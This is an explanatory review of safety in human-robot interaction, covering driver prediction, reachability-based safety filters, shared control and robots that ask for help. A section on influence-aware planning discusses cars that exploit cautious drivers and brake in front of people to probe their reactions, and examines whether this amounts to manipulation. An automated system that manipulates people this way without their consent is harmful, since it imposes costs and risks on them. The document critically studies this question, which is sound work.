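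Predicting several people at once is harder still. If each of ten drivers has three options, there are 59,049 combinations at a single moment, and drivers also react to one another. *SHARP* (2021), which describes a method for safe planning around people, extends its theory to groups but notes that the computation grows exponentially. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids the problem by having each automated car model its influence on one driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2023) plans for a group but assumes that the numbers describing each driver's behaviour are already known, which they rarely would be on a real road. Even for single drivers, Siebinga (2024) warns that the models in automated vehicles do not always generalise to real behaviour.

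### Choosing among human models

A crude model can work if the robot corrects it often. Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 people recruited online solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, which people rarely did. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the plan after each target its partner reached than when it kept to the original plan. But a robot on a motorway, unlike one solving a puzzle, often has no time to recover from a bad prediction.

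*Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that switches among three models of another driver as it drives. The model that needs the least computation predicts that the driver will keep the same speed and heading. The next assumes that the driver plans without regard to the car, and the one that needs the most computation treats the two as players in a game. The car switches to a more demanding model when the estimated gain in reward exceeds a penalty for the extra computing time. If the penalty were 10 points per second, for example, a model that took 0.25 seconds longer would have to improve the plan by more than 2.5 points. In simulated driving, this car performed about as well as one that always used the best model, with far less computation.

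Another way to save time is to simplify the game itself. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) restores the two-way influence that the leader–follower model removes, but leaves the fine detail of vehicle motion out of the strategic part. It argues that human drivers do much the same when they think a few seconds ahead.

Learned behaviour models use a neural network trained on recorded movements instead of an explicit reward. The network takes in the last few seconds of a scene and produces likely continuations. It may pick up habits that no engineer thought to list as features. But if its forecast doesn't depend on what the car is about to do, it misses how people will react to the car, as the moving-obstacle model does, however accurate it is on recordings.

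In the 86 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed in 2026, language models helped robots interpret context, hold conversations and adapt to what people need. This can help with prediction, because a robot that understands a request has a better idea of what its user will do next. But Wang and colleagues call the research largely exploratory, and its tasks and measures vary too widely to show whether language models forecast a person's next movement better than older methods do. They also cite a review of 250 papers which found that replacing a robot's separate speech, intent and perception modules with language models increased the computing load. The extra load is a bigger problem for a car that has to replan before a nearby driver moves than for a robot working out what someone wants for dinner.

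### Is planning to influence people manipulation?

In the merging example, the car gains 2 points by making the driver lose 3, and the driver never agreed to this. The method also rewards the car for exploiting caution, because drivers who dislike collisions more will brake more reliably, which makes it safer to cut in front of them than in front of aggressive drivers. Probing is perhaps harder to defend, because the car may brake in front of someone just to see how they react.

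One reply is that a car on a shared road influences people whether or not its planner accounts for this. For example, an overcautious car waiting at a junction holds up everyone behind it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defends deliberate influence as more efficient and, in many settings, safer. A partial answer to the charge of deception is that the modelled driver always anticipates the car's true plan, so the planner cannot gain by bluffing within a single plan. But the car replans after every step, so it can start to merge, see how the driver reacts, and withdraw, which would look much like a bluff to the driver.

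A stronger reply changes the car's objective. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) objects that the 2016 planner maximises only the car's own reward, and adds a "selfishness factor" that sets how much the other driver's reward counts. If the car in the example gave the driver's loss a weight c, merging would score 2 − 3c, and the car would wait whenever c exceeded two thirds. Bansal and colleagues tried six settings of the factor with 21 people in a simulator, and both vehicles merged sooner when the factor balanced the two rewards.

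*A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) studies two cars that meet on a road too narrow for both, and finds that an agent that considers the human's interests as well as its own scores well above a purely selfish one. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver, and finds that a model with this penalty fits recorded human driving better than one without it. So a car can be considerate without doing much worse itself, and human drivers seem to show some consideration already.

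However, courtesy relies on the same human model as influence. If the driver's real loss from braking is 6 and the model puts it at 3, a car that sets c at one half will merge, and the merge will count as considerate under its model. Someone also has to choose c, probably without consulting the other driver. A designer can at least measure the effect on that driver directly. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) does this for merging in a simulator, recording how safe people feel, how hard they have to work and how aggressive the other vehicle seems. It uses encounters between two human drivers as the baseline, since people also edge into each other's lanes.

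## How can a robot be kept safe when the prediction may be wrong?

A car that merges because its model predicts that the other driver will brake may crash if the prediction is wrong. Reachability analysis removes the dependence on that prediction by computing the states from which a controller can no longer avoid failure if the people around it do the worst thing possible within a stated limit. Engineers can then let the car plan with any human model and have the controller override the plan before the car enters one of those states.

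### A game against a worst-case person

The analysis starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which a moving car touches a pedestrian. A margin function g(x) is negative when the state x is inside the failure set and positive when it is outside. For a car, g can be the distance to the nearest person.

The current margin alone is a poor warning, since a car at motorway speed still has some margin 5 m from a pedestrian, even if it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore treat what happens next as a game. The controller tries to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, while an imaginary opponent, who chooses the person's movements within set limits, tries to make it as small as possible. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this opponent a virtual adversary. A controller that can keep clear of it can also keep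 clear of any real pedestrian who moves within the same limits.

The value function V(x) is the smallest margin that results when both players choose perfectly from state x onwards. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the equation for a controller that acts in steps:

V(x) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here u is the controller's action, d is the person's movement and f is the dynamics. The value of a state, V(x), is the smaller of its current margin and the best next value the controller can guarantee however the person moves in response. If V(x) is negative, the person can force a failure whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest set in which the controller can stay safe.

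Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², and a pedestrian 12 m ahead may walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. Contact with a stationary car does not count as failure. In the first second of braking, the car covers 7.5 m and the pedestrian 1.5 m, which leaves a gap of 3 m. In the next second, the car would need 2.5 m to stop and the pedestrian covers another 1.5 m, so the gap falls to −1 m and they collide. The equation carries this result backwards. The last state has a value of −1, the one before it has min(3, −1) = −1, and the first has min(12, −1) = −1. Braking at 12 m was therefore already too late to avoid a collision if the pedestrian kept walking. If the car had started braking at 14 m, the gaps would have been 14, 5 and 1 m, and the value at the start would have been 1.

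The opponent in this equation chooses after seeing the controller's action, which makes the answer slightly more cautious. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) equation, a type from classical mechanics, so engineers often call the method HJ reachability.

### What a safety filter guarantees

A safety filter applies the value function while the robot is running. In its basic form, it lets the ordinary planner control the robot as long as V is positive. When the system reaches the boundary of the doomed states, the filter switches to a fallback, the action that keeps V as high as possible. In the braking example, the planner can choose any action until the gap shrinks to 13 m, and then the filter applies full braking.

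The filter guarantees that a system starting outside the doomed states will never enter the failure set, however bad the planner is and whatever the person does within the limit. For this to hold, the person and every other disturbance must stay within the limit, and the equations of motion must be right. The filter must also have the exact state, act the instant the system reaches the boundary, and use correct values of V. Bajcsy and Fisac call this kind of guarantee an "if–then" certificate, because a failure can happen only if one of the assumptions is false.

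The fallback does not have to be the best one available. A car that could brake at only 2.5 m/s² would need four seconds and 20 m to stop, and the pedestrian could walk 6 m in that time. A filter with that fallback would still be safe, but it would have to step in at 26 m instead of 13 m.

Some of the conditions fail on every real robot. A computer updates its commands at intervals, so the system can cross the boundary before the next update. If the car in the example checks its state every 0.2 seconds, it can be safe at one check, 14 m from the pedestrian, and at the next be 11.7 m away and no longer able to avoid a collision. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) measured the effect on a simulated car moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The planner deliberately ignored obstacles, so safety depended on the filter. With updates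 every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11% of runs with the standard filter were free of collisions, although most collisions were shallow, with a median depth of 16 to 46 mm.

Borquez then enlarged the boundary to include every state from which the car could reach the doomed set before the next update. With this change, 67% to 86% of runs were safe. The rest failed because the value function was still computed as if the controller could act continuously.

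Robots also estimate their own positions from noisy sensors. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) add the size of the likely error to the state, so the unsafe region grows as the estimate gets worse. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that happened when a filter treated the estimate as exact. But the guarantee is weaker. The robot is safe with a chosen probability at each instant, but they have not established that probability for a whole journey, which gives the robot many more chances to fail.

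### How fast might the pedestrian be?

The car in the example needs 10 m to stop, which takes two seconds. Any distance beyond that comes from the limit the designer sets for the pedestrian.

| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Distance added | Gap needed at 36 km/h | Highest safe speed with a 13 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 0 m | 10 m | 41 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 3 m | 13 m | 36 km/h |
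| 5 m/s (running) | 10 m | 20 m | 27 km/h |

The car, the brakes and the street are the same in every row. With a pedestrian 13 m ahead, a car designed to allow for running has to slow to 27 km/h, and on a busy street it would probably have to drive that slowly most of the time. If the designer allows only for walking, the car can stay at 36 km/h, but the guarantee does not cover a child who runs.

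For cars, the widest limit is usually far too cautious. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) examined 15 recorded roundabout encounters between two cars, all of which had ended safely. They treated one car in each pair as automated and checked when a filter would have intervened. When the analysis assumed that the other driver might use their car's full range of steering and acceleration, the filter intervened in all 15 encounters.

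Tian and colleagues narrowed the limit in two steps. First, a learned predictor of the other car's path reduced interventions to nine. They then estimated from each driver's recent behaviour whether the driver was inclined to lead or to give way, and kept only enough of the likely accelerations to cover 90% of the probability, which reduced interventions to four. The method avoids needless braking, but none of the recordings contained a collision, so the test could not show whether the smaller limit would have prevented one. The smaller limit also excludes accelerations to which the model assigns a combined probability of 10%.

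Hu narrows the limit during the encounter. In a simulated road crossing, the person ahead may be a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 m/s. Over the two seconds of braking in the earlier example, those speeds would add 4 m and 16 m. The car updates the probability of each possibility as it observes the person, and drops one from the worst case when its probability falls below 20%. It can also plan around the information it expects to gain later, so it doesn't have to be as cautious at the start.

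If the car rules out a possibility that turns out to be true, the safety guarantee fails. Hu's simulated opponent learned to exploit this by moving in ways that kept the car uncertain about who the opponent was. Hu therefore certifies the filter only in situations where the car's inference is likely to be reliable.

### Measuring confidence in the prediction

For some robots, a worst-case analysis leaves no safe way to move. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) planned flights for a small quadcopter in a room 3.66 m square where a person was walking. The drone had to stay out of a 30 cm square centred on the person, at any height. It planned to fly at no more than 0.25 m/s, while the person walked at about 1 m/s and so could have caught it. If the analysis had allowed the person to walk anywhere, no state in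 the room would have counted as safe.

The researchers instead used a prediction and had the robot keep checking how far to trust it. They started from the noisily rational model, in which β sets how reliably a person picks the better action. A low β usually means the person is erratic, but Fisac and colleagues took it to mean low confidence in the model. If a person sensibly walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see, and the robot knows only where she is going, her detour looks random because the model leaves out the spill. A high β concentrates the prediction along the direct route to her goal, and lowering β spreads it around the room.

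The robot estimates β by Bayes' rule. After each step that the person takes, it multiplies the probability of each value of β by the probability which that value gave to the step, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose there are only two values, and the person can step in four directions, one of which leads to her goal. Under low confidence, each direction has a probability of 0.25. Under high confidence, the goal direction has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others about 0.033. The robot starts with even odds. If she steps away from the direct route, the probability of low confidence rises to

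0.25 / (0.25 + 0.033) = 88%,

and a second such step raises it to 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.033²), or 98%.

Confidence in the model recovers more slowly than it falls, because a step off the route is 7.5 times as likely under low confidence as under high, while a step towards the goal is only 3.6 times as likely under high confidence as under low. After four steps in a row towards the goal, low confidence would still have a probability of about 25%. The actual system tracks about ten values of β and gives less weight to older observations, so one detour does not lower confidence in the model for long.

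The robot uses these probabilities to calculate where the person might be at each future moment. The planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision is above 1%. It assumes the worst case for the drone's own errors. A separate reachability calculation gives a box around the planned position that the drone cannot leave, even in the strongest wind the designers allowed for. The planner counts a collision if the person might touch any part of the box.

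The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds, because the planner estimates the chance of a collision at each moment separately and uses the highest of these as its estimate for the whole path. A path with a 0.8% chance of collision at each of five moments would pass, although the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues accept that the approximation is optimistic. They rely on the robot to replan as the person gets closer and the estimated risk rises.

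They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter. They also flew a real one around a person as a demonstration. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always had high confidence and one that always had low confidence. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept further away from them than the other two did and reached its goal sooner. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. The three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

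The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues consider this reasonable for a small drone that is supposed to stay out of people's way, and point out that a person who also avoids the drone only makes a collision less likely. Their test could not challenge the assumption because it used recorded human movement, which cannot change in response to the robot. The assumption would also work poorly for a merging car, because the car would plan as if no other driver would ever make room for it.

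The method also has a built-in delay, because the robot's confidence in its prediction drops only after someone has done something unexpected. This delay matters little for a slow drone near a walking person, but a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m in the half second a pedestrian might take to make one surprising step.

### The operational design domain

Every guarantee so far depends on limits that someone has to specify. Engineers record them in the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system must operate safely. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes the car industry's standard on driving automation, which defines the ODD as the combined conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to operate".

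For an automated car, the ODD typically lists road types, speed ranges and weather. According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), the car should also detect when these conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, for example by pulling over. Bajcsy and Fisac also include assumptions about behaviour in the ODD. In their aircraft collision-avoidance example, the ODD limits the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can use, and the analysis protects against everything within those limits. The pedestrian's top speed in the braking example would likewise belong in the ODD.

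The developer usually sets the operating domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes expert-written domains as the normal practice and notes that several regulatory frameworks now use them. It proposes deriving the conditions from operating data instead, because experts struggle to list them all for a complex system. Other institutions can narrow the domain further. In an example from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a robot can drive down a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital's policy forbids it at certain hours. All guarantees that depend on the domain lapse outside it, even if the robot is physically able to operate there.

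Limits on how people behave are harder to monitor than limits on roads or weather. A car can check the forecast before it sets out and can usually see fog building up. But if its ODD assumes that pedestrians walk, the car leaves the ODD the moment a child, who can't know about this limit, starts to run. By then it may be too late to reach a safe state.

### Learned value functions

The classical method computes V on a grid that covers every combination of positions, speeds and angles. Borquez needed about 5 million grid points for a car described by three numbers. Each additional number multiplies the total, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grids in practice for at most six dimensions. Two cars, described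 by their relative position, relative heading and two speeds, already need five.

Neural networks avoid the grid by learning an approximation of V from sampled states or simulated experience. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists one learned example with 112 dimensions, based on a laser scanner, and another that works from camera images. But many of the survey's learned methods, including the one with 112 dimensions, model no disturbance, so they omit the worst-case opponent that motivated the analysis.

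*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a robot's fallback against an adversary in a game with 62 observed quantities and 12 action dimensions. The training converges to a local solution, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy slightly. A very different adversary strategy might still beat the robot, which the classical calculation would have ruled out.

A learned filter comes with no guarantee, but engineers can test it statistically. Hu describes sampling starting states from the region the filter calls safe, simulating a run from each and counting the failures. If none of N runs fails, the true failure rate is below ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the human model.) For example, 299 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the filter fails in at most 1% of cases. The result applies to situations drawn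 in the same way as the test, with people who behave as the simulated ones did.

More recent methods also learn how to represent the state, which helps with failures such as spilling sweets from an open bag that are easy to see but almost impossible to describe as positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change that list. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states count as failures. The method then solves the reachability equation inside the world model, so the robot can learn which states inevitably lead to failure without causing more real accidents.

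In a simulated car task simple enough to solve exactly, a filter that worked from images kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states that an exact controller could handle. A learned filter with access to the true state did so for 246. In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Filtering reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. In one unsafe run, the value function marked failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen.

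On a real robot arm, a poorly trained controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it didn't prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the bags in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues say that the method lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can each be wrong. The method also doesn't model an opponent, so it shows that reachability can cover spills and toppled objects, but not yet how to protect a person who moves unpredictably.

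World models are especially unreliable where they lack data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how a model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations and predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous action. One remedy is to train several predictors and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This failed in a simulation in Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026), when a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors agreed but were all wrong, and the car crashed.

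Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. This made the car turn away from the obstacle in time. Fisac and colleagues did much the same with β, but they checked a model of one person, while Cao and Bansal check a model of the whole scene. The guarantee bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter allows for, but not how often the robot crashes.

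Compression causes a different problem, because the world model may give a safe situation and a dangerous one nearly the same latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure the effect by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and counting the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 30 of 100 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 to refuse every dangerous action in the data. A filter can therefore meet a strict limit on missed dangers but refuse so many safe actions that it is nearly useless. In their navigation task, the best results came from planning with the world model and using a separate network trained only to distinguish safe from unsafe.

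Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested a learned filter on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, using a camera and a laser scanner. The filter adjusted only the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, and left the joints to the robot's own walking controller. Li fine-tuned it on recordings from the real robot before the final tests. The obstacle was a stationary blue bin, so the tests did not cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians.

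### What the mathematics takes as given

The equation for V starts from a failure set that someone has chosen. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user makes this choice directly by showing the robot an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter adapts to it at run time. In the braking example, the failure set had to exclude contact with a stationary car. Otherwise, a pedestrian could keep walking until she touched the car, and no gap would be long enough unless the car reversed. The failure set also excludes stopping a hand's width from someone, even if that frightens her badly.

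Bajcsy and Fisac would define failure as the violation of a person's critical needs, which can include financial ruin or psychological harm. The sources they list for these needs are rules that society and designers agree on, common sense, what a person tells the system, and what the system infers from that person's behaviour. Each source gives a different failure set, and the analysis will guard against whichever one it is given.

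Setting a limit on the human actions a robot plans for also means judging whom to protect. Bajcsy and Fisac allow designers to exclude reckless behaviour, such as a person knowingly taking a harmful action. They also see an advantage in wide limits, which cover people whose behaviour is rare in the training data. Using predictions to narrow the limit makes it more likely to exclude someone who moves in an unusual way, perhaps because of a disability.

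Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fisac and colleagues leave this to the system's designers or operators, and chose 1% for their own demonstration. A robot with an actual collision risk of 1% in every encounter would have a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 encounters. But lowering the threshold can keep a robot from finishing its task. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues also tested an older kind of filter that rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. When they halved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the robot toppled blocks in 11 of 50 runs instead of 14, but the number of runs in which it toppled nothing and still failed to lift the block rose from 2 to 35. That trade is hardly worthwhile to prevent toppled blocks, but it might be to prevent injuries to people.

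## How can a person and a machine share the controls?

A safety filter can correct a person's actions as well as a planner's. In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control the same wheelchair, robot arm or car, and the designer has to decide what happens when their commands differ. One design averages the two commands. Another leaves the person in control until danger is near, then lets the machine override them. A third has the machine do the task and request help when its uncertainty is high.

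### Blending the two inputs

Nearly a million American adults with physical disabilities need help with eating, according to Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*. A robot arm could help some of them eat without a carer, but it is hard to steer seven joints with a two-way joystick. Blending adds the machine's contribution to the person's:

a = (1 − w)·a_h + w·a_r,

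where a_h is the person's action, a_r is the machine's, and the weight w runs from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the machine alone).

To choose a_r, the machine has to estimate what the person is reaching for. Jeon and colleagues' robot assigns a probability to each possible goal, updates it after each joystick movement, and heads for the average of the goals' positions, weighted by probability. If tofu is 10 cm to the left and a chip is 10 cm to the right, the machine's contribution points midway between them at even odds. When the tofu's probability rises to 80%, it points 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cm to the left.

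An average of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, a wheelchair might approach a pillar that blocks every direction within 10° of straight ahead. The user steers 20° left and the machine steers 20° right, and either would miss the pillar. With equal weights, the chair drives straight into it. If the machine's weight is w = 0.3, the chair heads 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8° left and still hits the pillar, as it would at any weight between 0.25 and 0.75. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this failure, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when it will happen.

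Trautman argues that this happens because the machine plans without considering the person's plan and then offers only its single best action. In the example, the machine may have rated going left almost as highly as going right, but the average loses that information. Trautman would keep probabilities for the whole paths that the person and the machine might take. The system would then choose the combination of paths that best balances safety, efficiency and agreement between person and machine, and the chair would probably go left.

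A simpler remedy is to lower the machine's weight when it and the person disagree. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), the weight of a legged robot's controller drops from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moves the joystick. With the same change, the wheelchair would turn 16° left instead of 8° and would miss the pillar. But this works only if the person's input is safe. In the legged robot's user study, sharing control reduced the operators' effort but did not significantly improve safety.

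*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) averages the person's and the machine's commands, then applies a safety filter. Ten people in virtual reality used a seven-joint arm to move three cubes through clutter into a basket. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than steering without assistance. Adding the filter reduced collisions, but there were fewest with the filter and no blending. Some participants preferred no help and others preferred filtered help, though with so few people the differences in their workload ratings were not significant.

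In plain blending, neither the person nor the machine can fully override the other. If the machine's commands have a weight of 0.3, a wheelchair user who has seen a step cannot fully cancel them, and the machine cannot stop a user who is driving into a wall.

### Overriding the driver near danger

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compares two ways for a machine to override a racing driver. One, the last-resort filter, is the basic safety filter with a person in place of the planner. The driver has full control until the value function V falls to zero, and then the fallback takes full control of the steering, throttle and brake. The fallback ignores what the driver is doing, so the change can feel abrupt. A driver turning gently left may find the car braking hard and steering right a thirtieth of a second later.

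A control barrier function lets the machine step in earlier and change less. It is a margin h that is positive in the safe states, and the controller must always have an action available that satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x),

where x′ is the next state and α is a number between 0 and 1. In words, the margin may shrink by at most a fraction α in one step. If α = 0.2 and h = 5, the next margin must be at least 4, and the ones after that at least 3.2 and 2.56 if each falls as far as the rule allows. The permitted loss gets smaller as the margin does, so the margin never drops below zero.

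The second filter picks the action nearest to the driver's that meets this condition. Suppose h = 5, the next margin must be at least 4, and pressing the brake by a fraction b gives a next margin of 3 + 2b. A driver who presses it by 20% would get only 3.4, so the filter raises the braking to 50%, the least that gives 4. The last-resort filter would not have acted yet, but it might have to brake fully later. A larger α delays the intervention. Oh and colleagues used 0.3, which would require a next margin of only 3.5 and so 25% braking.

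They used V itself as h and trained a neural network to estimate it from 12.8 million steps in a racing simulator. Safety was unsatisfactory when the filter searched all possible actions with this estimate, so the filter instead tests 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and uses the permitted point nearest the driver's action. This is also a blend, but the filter checks each average before using it and gives the machine as little weight as the condition allows. On the wheelchair, it would leave the left turn unchanged if the turn already met the condition. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a related mixture of a main controller and a backup. It is provably safe, but it does not find the best compromise between the two near the boundary.

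With either filter, the machine has the last word near danger. A smaller α means that it takes over part of the control earlier.

### The racing study

Oh and colleagues tested both filters on 83 people, who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals. A slower car on the track encouraged them to overtake. The smooth filter assisted 29 drivers and the last-resort filter another 29, while 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten in their assigned condition, then five more without help. To control for a placebo effect, the researchers told all three groups before the middle session that they might receive AI assistance. Arrows on the screen showed how a filter was changing the steering and braking.

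The researchers counted how often drivers left the track or hit the other car, and measured how much the filters changed the drivers' inputs and how jerky the ride was. Drivers also rated their confidence, sense of control, smoothness and satisfaction on five-point scales.

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the drop in collisions was not significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The smooth filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the drivers' inputs by about 40% less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where each control runs from −1 to 1). Its drivers also had a smoother ride and felt significantly more in control than the last-resort group, and they were more satisfied than both the last-resort and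 unassisted groups. Oh and colleagues report averages and significance levels but no standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the differences in how drivers felt mattered.

The paper concludes that the smooth filter does not reduce the sense of control compared with having no filter. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because unassisted drivers reported the most control and a study with fewer than 30 people in each group could miss a real difference. In a further test with an automated driver in place of a person, a smaller α made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more.

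The filter's protection against collisions is also weaker than a worst-case guarantee. Oh and colleagues did not train it against a hostile opponent, because such an opponent could swerve into any car alongside it, so the filter would have made overtaking impossible. The simulator gave drivers no sensation of motion, and a crash only reset the car. In the final session, both groups that had used a filter became slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not significant, but Oh and colleagues see a possible sign of over-reliance.

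### Robots that ask for help

A person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding whether the robot should act or ask. A language model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot discards every option below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose.

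The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Suppose researchers collect 19 scenarios, record the probability the model gave to the right answer in each, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 17th is 0.30, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking once it is added, so its right answer has a 17 in 20 chance, or 85%, of staying on the list. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets out this ranking argument in general form. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list, so the robot asks the person which one they mean. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave it 0.90,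 only that option would remain and the robot would act.

The argument works even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen scenarios, it needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. More importantly, new tasks must resemble the ones used to set the threshold, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must see the objects and be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

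*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with tasks that the robot may be unable to do. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a language model judge which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If several options are left, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take over and guide the arm. With this method, people intervened in 6% of steps when the robot had to put a cup in a bin, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Asking about ambiguous instructions raised success by 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials.

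In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how far a robot's next action will be from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the predicted error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run complete tasks at many candidate values and keep those with so few failures that the result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were above the target. From these, they choose the value that makes the robot ask least often. They tested three robot controllers in simulation and met the target in 11 of 12 settings.

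| Test | How often the robot asked | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen | 67% of tasks | 51% | 76% |
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | 58% of steps | 38% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, MiniVLA controller | 21% of steps | 52% | 63% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA controller | 33% of steps | 57% | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0-FAST controller | 49% of steps | 63% | 72% |

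The tasks differ too much for the rows to show which method is better. The timing of requests matters, because the π0-FAST controller succeeded only 65.5% of the time when it asked for help equally often but at random. On the longest tasks, the same controller asked for help at 66% of steps and still failed more than half the time. The "expert" in Liu and colleagues' tests was another trained controller, so the results do not show how a person would cope with a request at every second or third step.

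Other recent work raises doubts about parts of the approach. *INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline, and got its most reliable help requests from a network trained on detailed labels. *VLAConf* (2026) studied a single handover to an expert controller at help rates of roughly 10 to 30%, but it used complete recordings to select the attempts that needed help, which a working robot could not do.

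The robot decides whether to ask a question, and the person has the final say only if it does. If the metal bowl is the only option above the threshold, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. With a target of 85%, the right answer can be missing from the options above the threshold in up to 15% of cases. Robotaxis also largely decide for themselves when to call a remote assistant.

### Who should prevail when they disagree?

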